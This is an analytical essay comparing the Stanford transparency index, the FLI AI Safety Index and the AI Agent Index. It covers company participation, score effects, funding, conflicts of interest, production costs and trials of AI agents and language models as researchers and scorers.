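| Transparency index, 2023 | Objections to draft scores | 10 | No reports requested |
| Transparency index, 2024 | A report on 100 indicators | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Transparency index, 2025 | A report on 100 indicators | 23 | 7 (30%) |
| Safety index, December 2024 | Survey answers | 6 | Answers in an appendix |
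| Safety index, July 2025 | Survey answers | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Safety index, December 2025 | Survey answers | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Safety index, July 2026 | Survey answers | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Agent index, 2024 | Comments on entries | 67 products | A higher share than in 2025 |
| Agent index, 2025 | Comments on entries | 30 products | 23%, with substantive comments on 4 products |

The Stanford team's participation rate fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, partly because the team approached different companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, list everyone they contacted for the second edition, and Wan and colleagues name nearly everyone contacted for the third. Fourteen companies are on both lists. Eleven of them wrote a report in 2024 and seven did in 2025, a fall from 79% to 50%. The four that stopped were Anthropic, Microsoft,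 Mistral and Stability AI. None of the companies on the 2025 list alone, such as Apple, Nvidia and DeepSeek, wrote a report. (Wan and colleagues say that ten of the companies they contacted stayed out altogether but name only nine, so one company is missing from this comparison.)

Cooperation with the safety index has increased since mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but none from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind or Meta. Fortune (2025) reported five responses out of eight that December. Cumming wrote that five companies had taken part "for the first time", but not all five were new, because xAI, one of the five, had already answered in July.

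Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded in July 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had responded before. The response rate fell slightly from December only because the institute had added Mistral. Among the seven companies in every edition since July 2025, the number responding rose from three to five over the year.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* also included a survey, so every edition has included one.

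Staufer and colleagues attribute the agent index's lower response rate in 2025 to the absence of academic groups, which had replied readily the year before. That could account for a large drop. If companies had replied about 23% of the time in both years, and all 18 academic groups in the first edition had replied, the overall rate would have fallen from 44% to 23%.

The three records don't show a general retreat from outside scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports for Stanford in 2025 and answered the institute's survey in 2026. Anthropic wrote no report in 2025, but it discussed its draft scores at length with the Stanford team. Wan and colleagues say it's unclear whether the company put in more or less effort than in 2024.

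### Why companies decline

Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard in 2025, without saying which company gave which. One company didn't consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

The argument about business customers has some merit. Several companies told the Stanford team in 2024 that they share much more with their customers than with the public, and the index gives no credit for private disclosure. Some also asked the team to mark indicators as not applicable to their business, but the team couldn't because every indicator is worth either one point or none. Still, the three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Some developers also said in 2024 that they were taking part because customers had asked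 about the transparency of their products.

Disclosure takes staff time. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a large developer may have to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before it releases a fact. But Writer and AI21 found the time with far fewer employees than Apple or Nvidia, so when a company says it's too busy, part of the reason is that it has other priorities.

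Companies also have reasons to withhold particular facts. Google told the Stanford team that details about training data could help attackers poison it, meaning that they could plant material to corrupt a model. It also argued that figures on computing power become revealing in combination with other facts. A common rule of thumb explains how:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

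where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third. AI21's disclosures in 2024, of 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens, imply a model with roughly 83 billion parameters. So Google's concern is reasonable, but it justifies withholding some of these figures rather than all of them.

Disclosure can also carry large legal risks, because a developer that names its data sources may help future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case as part of the continuing litigation over training data. Aleph Alpha, a German company, told the Stanford team in 2024 that it couldn't give outsiders access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

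Secrecy can explain a company's low score but not its refusal to write a report, because a company can leave some answers blank and still take part. In their 2025 reports, Google acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33.

A company may refuse to take part because it expects a low score. In 2024 any company could avoid a score by refusing. In 2025 the team scored six companies without their reports because it considered them too important to leave out. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and others still declined and received no score. If the team always scored the most important developers, those developers would have more reason to cooperate, since by refusing they would only lose the chance to present their own evidence.

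### Why team-prepared reports score lower

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Companies can add facts that no outside researcher could find, and companies that decline to write a report may be less open in general.

The gap is partly due to unusually high scores from IBM, Writer and AI21, which averaged 78 points. The other four companies that wrote their own reports, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the index team prepared, scored 46, more than any of those four. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, one for rewarding outsiders who find flaws and one for its policy on keeping and deleting user data.

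Some facts were very unlikely to reach the index without a company's help. On 33 of the 100 indicators, only reports that companies prepared themselves earned a point. Twenty of these indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as an organization chart of the staff involved, which companies rarely publish. The gap was also widest on resources, where companies whose reports were prepared by the index team earned about a quarter as many points as those that prepared their own. They earned 57% as many on the model and 51% on its use. (Wan and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all the indicators, but they match the published totals only as ratios between the two groups.) IBM accounts for some of the difference between the groups, since it alone scored on six of the 33 indicators.

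Wan and colleagues tested whether the companies with team-prepared reports are also less open, using six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights. A company can't earn these points by disclosing private information on a form. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

The second group earned 76% as many of these points as the first. If the same ratio held for all 100 indicators, the second group would have averaged about 41 points instead of 25. General openness would then explain 13 points of the gap, and the other 16 would come from companies supplying information that the team couldn't find.

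This estimate is fragile because all 13 companies earned the same two of the six points, for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Without those two indicators, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5 out of four, a ratio of 58%. Applying that ratio to the whole index gives the second group 31 points, so general openness would account for 23 of the 29 points.

Other results in the paper show where the difference comes from.

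| Public indicators | Seven companies that wrote reports | Six with team-prepared reports |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use; change log | 14 of 14 points | 12 of 12 |
| Open weights; training code | 4 of 14 | 2 of 12 |
| Intermediate tokens; guide to responsible use | 14 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
| All six | 32 of 42 | 21 of 36 |

Two indicators account for most of the difference between the groups. One covers the guide to responsible use, and the other covers whether users can see intermediate tokens, the text that some models generate while working toward an answer. A company's help might still matter here, because researchers can overlook a guide on a developer's website that the company could point them to. Two indicators and 13 companies are too little evidence to say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

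The 2024 edition provides another rough estimate. New disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score that year. If they added as many points for the companies that wrote reports in 2025, they would explain about half of the gap. In 2024, AI21 gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, which suggests that the effect of cooperating varies widely between companies.

Both explanations probably matter, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Running both methods in parallel would measure the effect of cooperation directly. The Stanford team could also mark each answer as already public or newly disclosed, as it did in 2024, and publish two scores, one for what a diligent outsider can find and one for what a company will reveal when asked. Readers could then follow the first score even if a company stopped cooperating.

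Preparing its own report doesn't always help a company's score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave points for documents that the company itself hadn't thought sufficient. In 2024, if a company left an answer blank, they accepted the blank and gave no point.

### What cooperation does to the safety grades

Companies that answered the institute's survey did not consistently score higher than those that didn't. In July 2026, the five that answered took the top five places and averaged 1.83, against 0.58 for the four that didn't. A year earlier, the three that answered averaged 1.32, against 1.46 for the other four, and Anthropic came first without answering.

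Answering the survey doesn't seem to have raised grades by much over that year either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta began answering and gained an average of 0.18. OpenAI and Z.ai, which answered in both July editions, gained 0.22. These groups are tiny and the panel of experts changed, so the comparison could hide a modest effect.

Not answering the survey directly lowers a company's score only slightly, because participation is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If an expert weights the ten equally, going from an A to an F on that indicator would lower the company's overall score by 4.0 / 60, or about 0.07. That would account for only a small part of the 0.52 drop in xAI's score between December 2025 and July 2026.

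The indirect effect on scores may be larger. The survey's section on whistleblowing has 16 questions, and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Experts grading a company that doesn't answer may therefore have little evidence for most of the governance domain. In July 2026, xAI received an F in governance after not answering, but Z.ai also received an F although it answered, and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without answering.

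Survey answers also include claims that the experts can't check. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that cooperates supplies more evidence, but it also has the most to gain from a good grade.

### Facts that companies publish because someone asked

In 2024 the 14 developers made 233 new disclosures in the reports they prepared, an average of 16.6 indicators each. New information accounted for about half of the points that AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer each scored. Developers most often disclosed new information about the labor used to create training data. Aleph Alpha, for instance, disclosed that it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labor law.

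Companies disclosed some new facts that earned them no points. For example, several said they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage, but this fell short of what the indicator required.

The process also led Stability AI, which makes image and video generators, to substantially revise its model card. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal procedures for preparing their transparency reports. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an index gives companies concrete targets and strengthens the position of employees who already want more openness.

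New disclosures aren't necessarily accurate. Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours, but running that many chips for that long comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours. Perhaps the chips were idle half the time, or one of the figures is wrong. The index team gives points for disclosure, so an error like this might not affect a company's score.

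Imitating the sample answers, as IBM did in 2025, can make a report more useful because it puts real facts in a convenient form. On risk evaluation, IBM listed its model's results in seven categories, such as deception and violence, instead of sending readers to a technical report. It also broke down its model's $10 million cost into $4 million for data processing and $2 million for each of three stages of experiments and training.

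But a company that follows the examples may also gain points for information it had already published in a less convenient place. Wan and colleagues say companies used to write generally about the subject but now address the exact elements required for a point, and they attribute these more uniform answers to the examples. A higher score can therefore reflect a better understanding of the form as well as greater openness.

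### Changing companies and measuring them

The Stanford team wants its index to influence companies as well as measure them, and Wan and colleagues classify it as a tool for both. On this view, it hardly matters whether Writer published its carbon emissions out of principle or to gain a point, because the public can now read the figure. The effort a company puts into its report does not undermine the result either, since disclosure always takes effort.

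One objection to relying on developers' cooperation is that the scores then partly measure how hard a company worked on the index. Wan and colleagues concede that companies' effort considerably influences their scores. Suppose the one employee who fills in the form carefully leaves a company. Its score could fall by 20 points the next year even though its website, policies and technical reports are as informative as before. The disclosures the employee obtained were valuable, but the fall would be weak evidence of a change in the company's wider habits.

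*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examined this problem in the U.S. News & World Report rankings of US law schools. Schools shifted money and staff toward whatever the magazine counted. Some moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programs that the ranking left out, and some gave temporary jobs to their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Espeland and Sauder also describe a self-fulfilling effect, in which applicants responded to small differences in rank, so a school that slipped could attract weaker students and then deserve its lower place.

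An AI company that chooses which of its models the Stanford team scores can leave out a poorly documented one, much as law schools left out part-time students. Bommasani and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also found that companies tended to meet the easier requirements on a subject. Twelve of the 14 developers in 2024 described their models' risks, but only five had published an evaluation of unintentional harms and four an evaluation of deliberate misuse. This pattern doesn't prove that companies gamed the index, because describing a risk has always been easier than measuring it.

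Ratings can also lead to substantial changes. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, especially if it rated them poorly. Passing a criminal law takes more than filling in a form, although it doesn't guarantee enforcement. The United States can restrict aid to countries in the lowest tier, a power that no AI index has.

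Bommasani and colleagues draw on two studies closer to their own work. In one, Kogen (2022) examined the 2018 edition of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which rated 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen used internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Interviews can show how a rating comes up in a company's discussions, but the people who agree to talk about an index may be the ones who took it most seriously.

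The other study, by Raji and Buolamwini (2019), had a comparison group. An audit in 2017 had found that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three companies had reduced the disparities considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, showed disparities as large as those the first audit had found. This is good evidence that public criticism can improve a product, because the auditors tested the systems themselves rather than relying on what the companies wrote.

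The Stanford researchers made a similar comparison in 2024. The eight developers they had also scored in 2023 averaged about 58 points and the six newcomers averaged 57.5, so having been scored before made almost no visible difference. But all 14 had just written reports with the team's help, which may have hidden any effect of the earlier scoring. The result fits the idea that companies disclose more while they are preparing a report for the index, and there is little sign that a published score changes their habits afterwards.

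The researchers could test whether the influence lasts by checking if a company repeats the same facts in its own documents when it releases its next model, before they send it another form. AI21 dropped its emissions figure when it released its next flagship model, and counting the facts each company keeps or drops would show how often this happens. The count would also help distinguish what companies disclose voluntarily from what they disclose only when asked, at least until laws require them to disclose some of the same facts.

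The agent index depends least on cooperation, which makes it easier to repeat under the same conditions. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products, so nearly all the entries reflect what researchers could find in public. If half the developers replied next time, many of the blank safety fields might be filled even if no company had published more on its own initiative. Staufer and colleagues could prevent confusion by marking every entry they changed after hearing from a developer.

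## Who pays for the indexes and who does the work

Stanford CRFM has named the funders of its index only once, for the 2023 edition. It acknowledged money from the Hoffman-Yee program, a grant competition at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and from AI2050, a grant program at the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures, but gave no amounts. The papers on the 2024 and 2025 editions name no funder, and the researchers don't say what the index costs to produce.

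The later editions probably drew on the general budgets of the researchers' universities, which pay professors and support doctoral students across many projects. Funding of this kind makes an index easy to start, because nobody has to win a special grant first, but it also means that no funder has publicly promised to pay for the next edition. The researchers thank the same designer for the charts in all three editions.

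### Donors and partners of the Stanford index

Both funders of the 2023 edition had links to companies it covered. Reid Hoffman, who funds the Hoffman-Yee program with Michelle Yee, co-founded Inflection AI. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Futures, is a former chief executive of Google. The conflict-of-interest statement covers the researchers' ties but not the donors'. Neither company seems to have benefited. Inflection finished in the bottom three and scored no points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, and Google scored 40, close to the average of 37.

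In 2025, Wan and colleagues disclosed that HAI and its Center for Research on Foundation Models, where the index is based, have relationships with many of the rated companies, including partnerships with Google and IBM. They say these relationships had no effect on the methods or results, but don't say whether the partnerships bring in money, or how much. The disclosure statements for the first two editions cover only individuals, so readers can't tell whether the partnerships are new.

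IBM, a partner, got the highest score in the history of the index, which could raise suspicions of favoritism. But Google, the other named partner, scored 41 and lost 6 points. Anyone can also check the answers in IBM's published report against the 100 questions. This is a good safeguard against favoritism in scoring but helps less against favoritism in choosing the questions, although nothing in the published record suggests any.

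### The people who score the companies

The Stanford team has been unusually stable. Six researchers at Stanford, one at MIT and one at Princeton wrote the 2023 paper. All eight except Daniel Zhang returned in both 2024 and 2025, and Alexander Wan of the University of California, Berkeley, joined as first author in 2025. Scorers who have worked together on every edition are more likely to read a question the same way each time. This gives some reassurance about comparing 2023 with 2024, because the questions also stayed the same between those years.

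The team running the index may change. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre were doctoral students when it began, so their positions were temporary. The papers don't mention a permanent position for running the index.

Kevin Klyman, who led the first two editions with Bommasani and was one of four lead authors of the third, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finalized every score before then, that Klyman took no part afterwards, and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. But their timeline shows the team finalizing scores from September to December. Both accounts can be true if the team settled the scores in September and spent the remaining months checking and writing. A dated copy of the final scores would show whether they were settled before Klyman took the job.

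Wan and colleagues don't say when Klyman and Google began to discuss the job. That date would be more informative than the start date, because the talks may have been under way while companies were contesting their draft scores in August and September. There is no sign that Klyman favored Google, but other teams will face the same problem, since the companies they rate are also likely employers of people qualified to rate them. A researcher could stop scoring a company as soon as job talks begin.

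Several other authors have disclosed ties to the industry:

- Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, a year before the team published a score for the company. Liang also co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers and so gains when developers release their weights.
- Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and worked in 2023 on projects affiliated with BigCode, whose group came first in the 2024 edition.
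- Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The 2025 paper compares the scores of companies that signed the code with those that didn't.

Experts in a small field can hardly avoid such connections, and the researchers deserve credit for listing even a Google post that Liang left in 2012. But Wan and colleagues don't say which two people scored each company, so readers can't check whether anyone scored a recent employer.

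The index also has an advisory board, with the same five members in 2024 and 2025: Arvind Narayanan, Daniel E. Ho, Danielle Allen, Daron Acemoglu and Rumman Chowdhury. According to Stanford CRFM, the board meets with the team regularly and advises on how to measure transparency, compute scores and present findings. Three of the five work at Stanford, MIT or Princeton, the universities that founded the index, so the board isn't wholly external. Its stated duties don't include raising money or finding successors for the team, the jobs that would matter most to a ten-year series.

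### An endowed advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute has much more money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million worth of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. The institute has since made many grants to other organizations, so the size of the gift doesn't show how much remains. But the donation freed it from having to find a new funder for each edition of the index.

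Paid staff do most of the preparation, and they work quickly. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose companies partly from a ranking of AI models dated 11 April, emailed its questionnaire on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. It published the results about three months after it started choosing companies. The Stanford team took a year over its last edition, but it also redesigned its questions and negotiated with companies over their scores.

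The institute's wealth makes it largely independent of the companies it grades, although Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, years before he founded xAI, which is now in the index. xAI's grade fell to an F in July 2026, which does not suggest favoritism.

The institute also campaigns on the subjects it grades, which is a greater concern. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Three of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and how it has engaged with proposed safety laws, on which the institute also lobbies.

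If an expert weights all ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on those three would raise a company's overall score by 0.2 (3 × 4.0 / 60), or about two-thirds of the step between a C and a C+. This is modest but larger than many of the changes between editions. A company's lobbying is some evidence of how seriously it takes safety, so it would be odd to leave it out. The statement is harder to defend as a measure of safety, because a company could oppose a ban and still test its models carefully.

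The institute also chooses the experts. It says it looks for people with expertise and no conflicts of interest, by which it seems to mean ties to the companies. Two of the seven experts in July 2026 lead their own advocacy groups. Sneha Revanur is the founder and president of Encode, a youth-led organization that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Krueger and most of the other experts are academics who study AI safety or governance.

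The institute picks the panel and its staff compile the evidence, so it has influence at every stage except the choice of letter grade. People with strong views can still grade fairly, and it would be difficult to find seven AI safety experts without any. The experts work unpaid, which keeps costs down and gives them no financial reason to please the institute, but also means that they can leave whenever their regular jobs get busy.

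### An index built on a fellowship

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge one source of funding, MATS, a program that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. It paid stipends to two of the nine authors, Leon Staufer and Mick Yang, and provided a research manager who helped with organization. The paper doesn't say who paid for the other seven authors' time. Most are at universities and may have worked on the index alongside their research or studies.

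The paper ends with statements on ethics, the use of AI tools and each author's contribution, but it has no conflict-of-interest statement. It should have one even if the authors have nothing to declare. Some MATS mentors work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the index covers agents from Anthropic and Google.

Staufer led the project and its data collection, developed the method, coordinated the annotators and made the charts. Stephen Casper of MIT, the first author of the previous edition, supervised this one with Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Luke Bailey and Kevin Wei also returned from the first edition, but the project changed its selection rules and most of its fields under its new leader.

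The authors promise to keep correcting errors reported through a form on the index's website. A research fellow's stipend ends after a fixed period, and someone then has to answer the reports without pay. The website has an MIT address but the lead author is at Cambridge, so even routine maintenance depends on people at two universities staying in touch.

### How much work an edition takes

The publishers don't report the hours they spend on an edition, but Wan and colleagues give enough detail to roughly estimate them for the 2025 Stanford edition. In the table below, the amounts of work come from their paper, but the times are assumptions, so the total could be wrong by half or more.

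| Task | Published amount of work | Assumed time | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and reviewing indicators | 100 indicators, January to April | Several people, part-time | 200–600 |
| Searching public sources | "Weeks of person effort" for 6 companies | 3–8 full-time weeks | 120–320 |
| Scoring | 1,300 scores, each made twice | 5–15 minutes per decision | 220–650 |
| Settling disagreements | 138 cases | 2 people for 10–20 minutes | 50–90 |
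| Handling company responses | About 246 updated disclosures | 30–60 minutes each, including emails and meetings | 120–250 |
| Writing and publishing | A paper, a website and 13 company reports | Several people, part-time | 300–800 |
| Total | | | 1,010–2,710 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, the total is 0.6 to 1.6 years of full-time work for one person. If an hour costs $60 to $100 in pay and overheads, the edition cost roughly $60,000 to $270,000. That doesn't include the time companies' employees spent on their own reports.

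Scoring takes up less than a quarter of the estimated hours, so it would be fairly cheap to keep scoring an old set of questions alongside a new one. Scoring the nine repeat companies on the 2024 questions as well would have required 1,800 more decisions (9 companies × 100 indicators × 2 scorers). At the same speed, that would take 150 to 450 hours, plus the time to find evidence on subjects that the new reports don't cover. The extra scoring would have cost perhaps $10,000 to $45,000, plus the cost of finding that evidence, and would have shown how much of the nine companies' fall in score came from the new questions.

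Automation could reduce the work of searching, although the Stanford team still checked everything its AI agent found. When companies write their own reports, the team doesn't have to search, but much of the work moves to the companies, which must agree to do it.

The agent index needed less labor, at least for filling in and checking its fields. Annotators filled in 1,350 fields, and a second person checked each one. If each field took 10 to 20 minutes to fill in and 3 to 5 minutes to check, the team spent about 290 to 560 hours on this work. That estimate excludes choosing the 30 products from 95 candidates, archiving the sources and writing the paper.

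The staff do most of the work on the safety index. Their grading sheets for July 2026 fill 85 pages and cover 333 combinations of company and indicator. If each of the seven experts spent 10 to 20 hours reading and grading, the panel contributed 70 to 140 hours. The institute's reliance on volunteers is less risky than it sounds, because it is easier to find seven people who will volunteer for two days each than one who will volunteer for a year.

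### Which kind of funding suits a long series

Judged by funding alone, the institute is the best placed to publish an index for ten years. But its leaders could decide that another campaign would reduce the risks from AI more, and no outside funder would require them to continue the index. A university will probably outlast any advocacy group, but it has no particular duty to continue a project after the researchers leave. The agent index looks the most fragile because its known funding supported two people and not the index itself. A project that relies on one person, as AI Lab Watch did until its updates ended in September 2025, is at even greater risk.

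The ranking is different for independence. The institute seems freest of the companies' money but has the strongest policy agenda. The Stanford team has less of an agenda, but its host has partnerships with companies the team rates. Little is known about the agent team's ties. Readers can make up for some of this by checking results against Stanford's company reports and the agent index's archived sources, but they can't check the institute's confidential grades.

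The groups also differ in how much they gain by repeating old work. An advocacy group can reuse its questions every time, because a new set of grades brings press coverage even if the method is familiar. The institute kept all its indicators in July 2026, whereas the two academic teams changed most of their questions in their latest editions. Three organizations are too few to prove that the source of funding explains this difference. The institute's questions are also looser than Stanford's, so the experts can adapt to new developments without rewording the questions.

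### Why academics prefer a new paper

Academic careers depend heavily on publishing original work. Hiring committees and journal reviewers look for what a paper adds, and a new set of questions is easier to present as a contribution than a third round of the old ones. The person who checks that 2026 scores are comparable with 2024 scores may spend months on work that takes up one paragraph in an appendix. Credit also goes disproportionately to the first author, so a newcomer who takes over an index has a reason to make it recognizably their own.

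A researcher who is unsure whether to revise a question or keep it has more to gain from revising it. This does not mean that the academic teams changed their methods to help their careers, and both had good reasons for their revisions.

The 2024 Stanford edition shows that academics can publish a repeat of an earlier index. Bommasani and colleagues reused the 2023 questions, and their paper passed peer review. But they had something new to report because both the list of companies and the method of gathering evidence had changed. A fifth or sixth edition with the same questions and similar scores would be harder to publish, even though a time series needs a long run of comparable results.

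Universities maintain some data projects for decades. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics at the University of Michigan has followed American families since 1968. It employs people whose main job is to collect and document the data, and it renews its public research grants by pointing to the many economists and sociologists who use the data. These researchers value unchanged questions because they can use them to compare parents with their children. The survey staff and the researchers who write new papers are mostly different people, so neither group has to sacrifice its career for the other.

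HAI's own AI Index has continued under a new leader, with a steering committee to oversee it. Despite its similar name to the transparency index, it is an annual report on trends in AI and doesn't score companies. Daniel Zhang was the first author of its 2022 edition and Nestor Maslej of the 2023 and 2025 editions, and both also worked on the first transparency index. The AI Index is easier to produce in one respect, because many of its figures can come from other organizations instead of from negotiations with companies over 100 questions each.

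The transparency index could copy the division of labor. One permanent employee could keep the archive, score the unchanged questions and publish the core results every year, leaving the academics free to design new indicators and write papers about them. By the estimate above, ten annual editions would cost $600,000 to $2.7 million in total. That is a small amount for Stanford or a large foundation, although older indexes have had trouble over similarly modest sums. The team would also need a funder willing to pay for an edition with no new methods.

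## Tests of AI systems as index researchers

Index teams may be able to save some labor by using AI systems. Both university teams tried this for their latest editions, but only for searching and checking. According to Wan and colleagues, no AI system set or proposed any of the scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### An AI agent against the Stanford team

The Stanford team built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 model and used it to research the six companies that hadn't written their own reports. For each of the 100 indicators, the agent received the definition, scoring notes and sample disclosure. It could make up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own sites and its pages on platforms such as GitHub, and could extract text from PDFs. Team members searched the same kinds of sources themselves, then compared their findings with the agent's.

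Each cell below shows the number of indicators on which the team found more relevant information, followed by the number on which the agent did.

| Company | Resources used to build the model | The model and its release | Use of the model | All 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 14 | 16 / 16 |
| Anthropic | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 10 | 9 / 13 |
| DeepSeek | 4 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 9 / 11 |
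| Midjourney | 1 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 8 |
| Mistral | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 12 | 6 / 17 |
| xAI | 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 8 | 4 / 13 |
| Average | 2.8 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 3.8 | 2.7 / 8.7 | 8 / 13 |

The agent found more information than the human team on 78 of the 600 combinations of company and indicator, and the team found more on 48. The judges belonged to the team, so any bias would probably have favored the humans.

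The agent did much better on how people use a model than on the resources used to build it. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about resources are usually deep in a few long documents, which a researcher has to read closely, while facts about use are scattered across many pages. The agent found something the team had overlooked on nearly a quarter of the 36 indicators about use.

The team's mistakes were mostly omissions. The agent also returned false positives, which looked relevant but weren't. For example, a search for the energy used to train a model might turn up a page about the company's purchases of renewable power. The agent's answers were much longer than the team's, which left more room for irrelevant material. Telling relevant information from irrelevant often took expert knowledge of the indicator, so the team reviewed everything the agent found. Wan and colleagues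 don't say how many false positives there were, which makes it hard to estimate how much time the agent saved.

The agent also scored each indicator 0 or 1, but the published comparison covers only the information found. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can help with searching, but it does not show that an agent can replace the scorers.

The index team searched without an AI agent in 2023, so part of Anthropic's 10-point gain between then and 2025 may come from a more thorough search in 2025.

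Models have improved greatly since the mid-2025 trial. A current agent would probably miss fewer facts in long technical reports and return less irrelevant material, but the team would have to repeat the comparison to measure the difference.

### Finding products and checking entries

The AI Agent Index used models for narrower jobs. To find candidates, Staufer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all in modes designed for long research tasks, for the most significant AI agents available. The researchers screened the resulting 95 names themselves and consulted two experts on Chinese AI to catch products the models had missed.

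The search would be hard to repeat exactly. The three assistants received different questions, and only ChatGPT was asked to look for gaps in an existing list. Newer models would probably name different products even if the market hadn't changed. The companies that make the assistants also have products in the index, although asking all three assistants limits any one company's influence.

The choice of model could affect whether a product qualified. The researchers measured how often people searched for each product online, using search terms generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If a later model generates more popular terms, a product could qualify without having become better known.

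GPT-5.2 also looked for errors in the finished entries. It searched the web for evidence on each field, then drafted a revised entry with sources, a confidence rating and a note of any discrepancies. An annotator checked every result and every source. The model was given the human annotation before it searched, which may have made it more likely to confirm a mistake. A model that filled in the field without seeing the annotation would provide a more independent check.

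### Language models as scorers

Several newer studies test whether models can do the scoring itself. The closest to a transparency index is *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), which assessed what the publishers of 26 models for writing software disclose about 20 ethical subjects, such as wages and emissions. It used Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights, to answer five yes-or-no questions about each document and subject. The questions get stricter, from whether the document mentions the subject at all to whether it gives something a reader can verify. The score is the number of consecutive yeses, from 0 to 5.

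Two of the researchers independently scored 80 sampled cases without seeing the model's answers. They gave the same score 79% of the time, and the model matched them 69% of the time. On a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect, the researchers scored 0.87 with each other and the model scored 0.80 with them. The sample is too small to rule out that the model agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other.

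The model had to quote a passage for every "yes" answer, and a program confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the source text. This check catches invented quotations but not real passages that the model misread. Some evidence also concerned the wrong model or version, because publishers often link one document to several releases.

Xu and colleagues also found that the choice of documents can reverse a trend. When they scored only model cards, they counted 14 large declines in disclosure between successive releases and 7 large improvements, but adding the documents the cards refer to changed the counts to 7 large declines and 16 large improvements. An automated index that followed links in one edition but not in the next could therefore report a false decline, even if it scored every document accurately.

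Safety frameworks are harder to score because the wording of a promise matters. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a Claude model to trace 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive framework versions. The model classified each commitment, for example as retained, weakened or removed, and recorded whether the company had announced the change. Zhu concludes that 75% of the changes that mattered weakened or removed a commitment, and that companies' accounts didn't clearly identify 64% of them.

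Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 cases individually. The review changed only 4 classifications of what had happened to a commitment, but it changed 56 classifications of whether the company had announced it. Most of those 56 moved from "silent" to "partially announced", a category Zhu added after the first pass, so they weren't simply the system's mistakes. Three further runs agreed closely with one another, but they used the same model, and only Zhu checked the coding. The results are plausible, but they are stronger evidence of the system's consistency than of its accuracy.

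*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with legal experts. Using 120 invented extracts from technical documents, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply with a given article of the European Union's AI Act. The models' agreement with the median expert rating ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is perfect agreement. These were 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

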